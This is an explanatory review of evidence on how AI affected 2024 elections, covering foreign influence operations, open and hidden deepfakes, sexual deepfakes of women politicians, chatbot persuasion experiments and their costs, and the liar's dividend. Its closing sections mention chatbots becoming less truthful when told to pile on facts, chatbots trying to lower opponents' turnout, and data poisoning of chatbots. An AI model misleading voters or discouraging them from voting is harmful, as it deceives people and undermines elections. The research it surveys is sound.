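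US intelligence agencies reported in September 2024 that AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them (*Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024*, ODNI, 2024). An official called AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool" (Michigan Public, 2024).

Russia had made the most AI content about the US election, in text, images, audio and video. Iran had used AI to write posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish. China was using AI-made news anchors to inflame arguments over drugs, immigration and abortion, but was not trying to affect who won. Yet the agencies concluded that Russian operators had staged a video in which a woman falsely accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. The overall judgement came six weeks before election day, and ODNI published no figures that would let outsiders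 check it. It does fit the DC Weekly study, in which AI more than doubled output without making the articles more persuasive.

The acceleration may matter more as AI tools spread. *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (Axios, 2025) cites an investigator at Alethea, a disinformation-detection company, who said AI had cut costs enough for many more firms to sell influence services.

### Promotion and mockery in the open

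Much of the AI-generated political content that Daepp and colleagues saw in India and Taiwan did not depend on fooling anyone. They sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the portrayal was flattering.

| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Flattering** | Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, as a dancing rapper | A candidate's speech dubbed into another language with the candidate's consent |
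| **Hostile** | Two opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure | A speech altered to include controversial statements |

Hidden, hostile fakes were relatively rare, although fact-checkers, journalists and officials had expected them to make up most of the AI-generated political content. One Indian political consultant made images "more cartoony" because viewers who liked the message "do not care whether the image is real".

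Kapoor and Narayanan say AI fakes had little impact because fakes were already cheap to make and remained hard to distribute. Daepp and colleagues emphasise the law and reputation instead. Indian creators told them they feared prosecution, or losing clients if a deception came to light, and some added watermarks for that reason. These fears restrain people who work under their own names but do little to restrain anonymous troll groups or operations based abroad, so the scarcity of forgeries by Indian creators is a poor guide to what foreign operators will do. The researchers also found their interviewees through contacts and referrals, and anyone secretly making forgeries had good reason not to volunteer.

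Indonesia had the most prominent case of open promotion. Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, campaigned for president with AI-generated cartoons that showed him as a likeable figure, and won. The cartoons were obviously not photographs, so researchers looking only for deception would miss them, but they were meant to change how voters saw a man with a violent reputation. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such cartoons would cost very little with or without AI, and that their influence depends on whether the press is free to offer a different account. The first point is hard to dispute for a presidential campaign, which could have hired an illustrator.

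### Help for candidates and voters

Some uses let people do things they otherwise could not. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages and had a clone of his voice read them to voters, who knew it was a clone. Venezuelan journalists presented critical news through AI avatars to avoid government retaliation. In Britain, fact-checkers used AI to decide which of politicians' claims to check first, and one candidate ran with a chatbot, "AI Steve", that recorded questions from the public and helped generate policy proposals, according to Stockwell.

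Candidates in Pakistan, Indonesia and India used AI more heavily for audio and video messages, according to *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024). Using AI to translate such messages is hard to classify as deceptive or honest. Kapoor and Narayanan treat it as non-deceptive when the campaign is open about it. Otherwise, a voter may believe that the candidate speaks their language, even though every word is what the candidate meant to say. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) combines two collections of cases from 2024 and sorts them into seven kinds of use, based on whether the speaker was authentic and whether the content was correct, rather than simply dividing them into deceptive and honest uses.

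### Sexual deepfakes of politicians

During the UK campaign, several women politicians discovered AI-made pornographic images or videos of themselves. Stockwell reports that many said they felt distressed and "sick". He warns that further cases could discourage women from standing for office, but gives no evidence that anyone had withdrawn. International IDEA found that in Brazil and Mexico, makers of such material disproportionately targeted women and LGBTQIA+ candidates.

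Kapoor and Narayanan call non-consensual images a real danger but leave them out of their argument, which concerns political misinformation. Their cost test would be least reassuring for these images. A campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars for a fake, but someone who wants to humiliate a local politician may not be willing to spend that much, and free software lets them make one anyway. The image also doesn't have to convince anyone, because a viewer who knows it is fake can still use it to harass the woman it depicts.

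## Did it mostly reach people who already agreed, and did it change anything?

CETaS found no conclusive sign that AI-generated falsehoods affected results in 2024. In evidence to a parliamentary committee, Stockwell said this was partly because the people who consumed deepfakes were often "ideologically pre-aligned" with them. On this account, the fakes deepened existing divisions and won over few undecided voters.

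Stockwell's evidence contains no figures on who saw each fake or how those people leaned beforehand. It cites two CETaS reports from autumn 2024, and the centre worked largely from public material. Without the platforms' own data, outsiders can see who posts, shares and comments on a fake, but not who sees it, so they miss an undecided voter who watches a clip and says nothing. The heaviest sharers of AI images on X leaned right, for instance, but that does not show the politics of people who saw the images without sharing them. CETaS's claim is therefore a plausible inference rather than a measured result.

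### The argument from demand

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, give a reason to expect that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it. People look for information that fits their worldview and are less sceptical when they find it. Some share it knowing it is false. Extra misinformation therefore competes for the attention of the same partisans, who already have plenty. This would explain why even crude fakes, such as video game footage, spread well.

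They add that the argument may apply best to close, polarised races where the main parties can reach voters about equally well. It is weaker where one side dominates the media or where many voters have no settled loyalty.

The argument relies on research into older kinds of misinformation. Simon and Altay quote a 2024 review by Budak and colleagues, which found that few people see false and inflammatory content online and that exposure is "concentrated among a narrow fringe with strong motivations" to look for it. They also cite a study in which people with unfavourable views of vaccines were much more likely to visit vaccine-sceptical websites.

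AI fakes may not follow the same pattern. Simon and Altay describe an analysis of 91,452 posts that X users had flagged as misleading. The AI-made posts were more often about entertainment and more positive in tone than the others. A funny picture of a politician can reach people who would never visit a conspiracy site, but it may also do less to change their minds.

Researchers studying AI content in the 2024 campaigns measured what people posted and how others responded. *The Meme Is the Message* (2024) found that AI-made visuals about the US election drew less engagement than other visuals, while the meme format raised engagement by 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that making content is easier than getting people to spread it, but it doesn't show what the viewers already believed.

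### How many votes could a fake change?

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 of 100,000 voters see a fake, 1,000 of them do not already agree with its message, and 1% of those 1,000 change their vote. The fake would then change ten votes, but that result depends heavily on each assumption.

| Assumptions | See the fake | Not already aligned | Share who change their vote | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
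| Starting case | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Wider reach | 50,000 | 5,000 | 1% | 50 |
| Less partisan audience | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1% | 50 |
| More persuasive fake | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| All three changes | 50,000 | 25,000 | 5% | 1,250 |

If all ten voters in the starting case switch from one leading candidate to the other, the margin moves by 20 votes, or 0.02 percentage points, which would change the result only in a near-tie. In the last row, the margin moves by 2.5 points, which would decide many elections. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that experiments measuring a message's persuasiveness leave out how many people it reaches.

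A fake is not more dangerous just because the electorate is small. At the percentages in the starting case, a fake would change a fifth of a vote in a council election with 2,000 voters. The risk rises if the percentages are higher in local races. Stockwell suggests they might be, because voters may be more open-minded about local candidates and fewer fact-checkers and election security officials monitor these races.

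The sum also leaves out any effect on the 9,000 viewers who already agreed. If the fake brought 1% of them to the polls when they would otherwise have stayed at home, it would add 90 votes, nine times as many as it gained by persuasion. So even if CETaS is right about the audience, the fakes could still have affected the count. Finding out would require measuring turnout as well as persuasion.

Supporters can also give money, sign petitions or volunteer. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults in which chatbots argued for one of eight causes. The conversations had sizable effects on political behaviour, and the actions participants could take included signing a real petition with their name and email address. The result shows that AI can influence more than stated opinions, but not that a deepfake would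 lead people who like it to act, because the experiments tested conversations with newer models.

Even when AI-generated content only reinforces people's existing views and doesn't change their votes, it can make them more hostile to the other side, which can lead to threats against candidates. Simon and Altay note that CETaS found people using AI to incite hatred of political figures during the British and European campaigns.

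### Would a large effect have left traces?

Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on the 2024 elections, but not subtler ones. They first argue that votes are hard to change by any means. Kalla and Broockman reviewed 40 field experiments and ran nine of their own, which increased the evidence on the persuasive effects of personal contact tenfold. The average effect in the new experiments was again zero.

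Aggarwal and colleagues studied an eight-month campaign that showed 1.7 million people an average of 754 political advertisements each, or about three a day. The campaign had only a small effect on turnout. This comes close to testing the objection that propaganda works through repetition.

Both studies are strong evidence about conventional campaigning in the United States, where voters have firm party loyalties and campaigns and their allies spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 cycle. They are less informative about countries with new parties and weak loyalties. Neither study tested a convincing forgery released just before polling day.

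Simon and Altay also argue that if AI had swayed voters on a large scale, it would have left clearer traces, such as gaps between the polls and the results or unusual patterns in voter engagement. This argument works for a sudden shift of, say, ten points, but it is weak for a one-point shift, which sampling error in a single poll can easily hide. Averaging many polls reduces the random error but not the mistakes that pollsters share. A gradual effect would be even harder to spot because it would look like ordinary week-to-week movement in opinion.

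Their other argument, that campaigns seldom used AI for persuasion in 2024, is more convincing, because material that hardly anyone uses cannot sway an electorate, however persuasive it is. But the argument holds only if researchers noticed most of the uses, and private messages and AI-written text are easy to miss.

Romania had the kind of polling surprise that Simon and Altay describe. Most polls had placed Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate, well behind, but he won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the scheduled run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

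On 4 December, Romania's president declassified intelligence documents that described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. About 25,000 accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one user had paid $381,000 to others who promoted Georgescu. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. In its ruling, the court objected to undeclared funding and to the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence. But it identified no AI-made video or text and did not estimate how many votes any of this had changed.

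The official findings therefore focus mainly on coordinated accounts and paid promotion. The people running those accounts may have used AI to write their comments, but the findings do not establish that. As in Slovakia, the gap between polls and results does not reveal its cause, since a deepfake, a paid influencer or discontent that pollsters missed could each produce it.

### What chatbots could do in an experiment

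The most serious challenge to the view that AI cannot move voters is a study by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025. About two months before the 2024 US election, the researchers recruited 2,306 Americans and asked how likely they were to vote for Trump or Harris. The participants rated the candidates on a 100-point scale and explained their preferences in writing. The researchers gave these explanations to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one candidate, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*.

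Voters exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot instructed to be respectful and factual, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Smithsonian Magazine puts the smaller shift at more than two points. About a third of the overall effect remained a month later.

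A 3.9-point shift on this scale does not mean that 3.9% of Trump voters switched, because someone whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump. The conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

The effects were larger where opinions were less fixed. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants) moved opponents' attitudes and voting intentions by about ten points. In Massachusetts, a chatbot arguing about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced a double-digit shift.

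These results appear to conflict with the argument from demand. Kapoor and Narayanan expected it to be extremely hard to get opponents to believe false claims, with or without AI. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots influenced opponents more than supporters, whose views they strengthened only slightly. Both can be true if the chatbots persuaded people mainly with accurate information. Most of their claims were accurate, though claims made for right-leaning candidates were less accurate in all three countries.

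A larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with almost 77,000 British participants, makes that explanation less comforting. Telling a chatbot to supply many facts made it more persuasive but less truthful. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60%, Science News reports.

These chatbot experiments don't measure what AI did in the 2024 campaign. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot and knew it would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes. A real campaign has to find people willing to have such a conversation.

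Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had tried to price that step months earlier. (This is a different team from the one that analysed posts on X.) In two experiments with 10,417 people, they found that a chatbot was about as persuasive as a campaign video when participants had to pay attention to one or the other. In the first, both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points at once and by about five a month later. They then estimated what it would cost to persuade someone outside an experiment:

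cost per person persuaded = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who are persuaded

Advertisements on Meta's platforms produced 55 conversations with the chatbot at $3.68 each. If 5% of those people changed their minds, the cost per person persuaded was $74. Paying people to talk to the chatbot lowered that cost to $53 on Meta and $48 on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that ordinary video advertising costs $100 per person persuaded, assuming five cents a view and a lasting effect of 0.05 percentage points.

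That comparison may make chatbots look cheaper than they are. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's experimental effect would remain in real life, and used the lowest answer, 1%. They assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. With the experts' median answer of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per person persuaded, a small fraction of the chatbot's cost. The researchers also counted changes of opinion about a policy as "votes", though these may not lead to votes for a candidate.

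When researchers offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73, fewer than 1%, wrote at least two messages. Even if the chatbot were as persuasive as it was in the experiment, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would change an estimated 57,000 minds. The laboratory results are therefore better evidence of what chatbots could do with a willing audience than of their effect on the 2024 elections.

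Newer models are more persuasive once they have that audience. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two further experiments with 19,145 people, who again had to pay attention. On immigration, four models released in 2025 raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The conversations were also longer, with a median of 614 words from the chatbot, up from 281 in the team's last experiment, so better models may not explain the whole gain.

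### Doubt about what is real

A fake can do damage without changing anyone's vote if it makes people doubt genuine information. Stockwell reports that some social media users in 2024 were confused about whether election material was authentic, but does not say how many. In Britain, people accused a Reform UK candidate of being an AI invention because the candidate's profile picture looked AI-edited. The candidate was real, but received online abuse. Stockwell blames exaggerated talk about AI threats for making it easier for such rumours to spread.

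Simon and Altay describe a small German experiment that gives this worry some support. People who saw a deepfake then rated all types of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them it was fake. But each participant saw only one short clip, and nobody checked whether the distrust lasted. Simon and Altay also cite an analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but tend to be too sceptical of true news. If so, warnings that teach voters to suspect everything could do more harm than good.

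Politicians can exploit that suspicion. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a crowd at Detroit's airport. The claim was easy to disprove because thousands of people had attended and many had photographed or filmed the event. It still gave Trump's supporters a reason to discount evidence of Harris's popularity, though it is unclear how many believed it.

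Schiff and colleagues ran the best-known test of the liar's dividend, in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians involved. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who stayed silent or apologised. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video.

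That exception may weaken as people learn how good fake videos have become. Simon and Altay doubt that AI adds much, since politicians denied true stories long before AI existed and partisans have always tended to believe those denials.

### Tactics that do not need agreement

The argument from demand applies less to the attempts to lower turnout that Stockwell described for CETaS in November 2025, because a voter can believe that a polling station has closed without liking the message. The best targets are the other side's supporters, as in the New Hampshire robocall. Chatbots can also try to lower turnout through persuasion. In Lin and colleagues' study, they tried to make people who favoured the opposing candidate less likely to vote, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*.

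Stockwell also warns of political parties whose conduct worsens such misuse, and of data poisoning, in which someone plants false material for chatbots to absorb and repeat. Poisoning avoids the cost that Chen, Kalla and colleagues measured, because the people it reaches have gone to the chatbot themselves. But in 2024 surveys from six countries, cited by Simon and Altay, only 5% of respondents had used generative AI to get the latest news. The figure was 7% in a broader 2025 survey.
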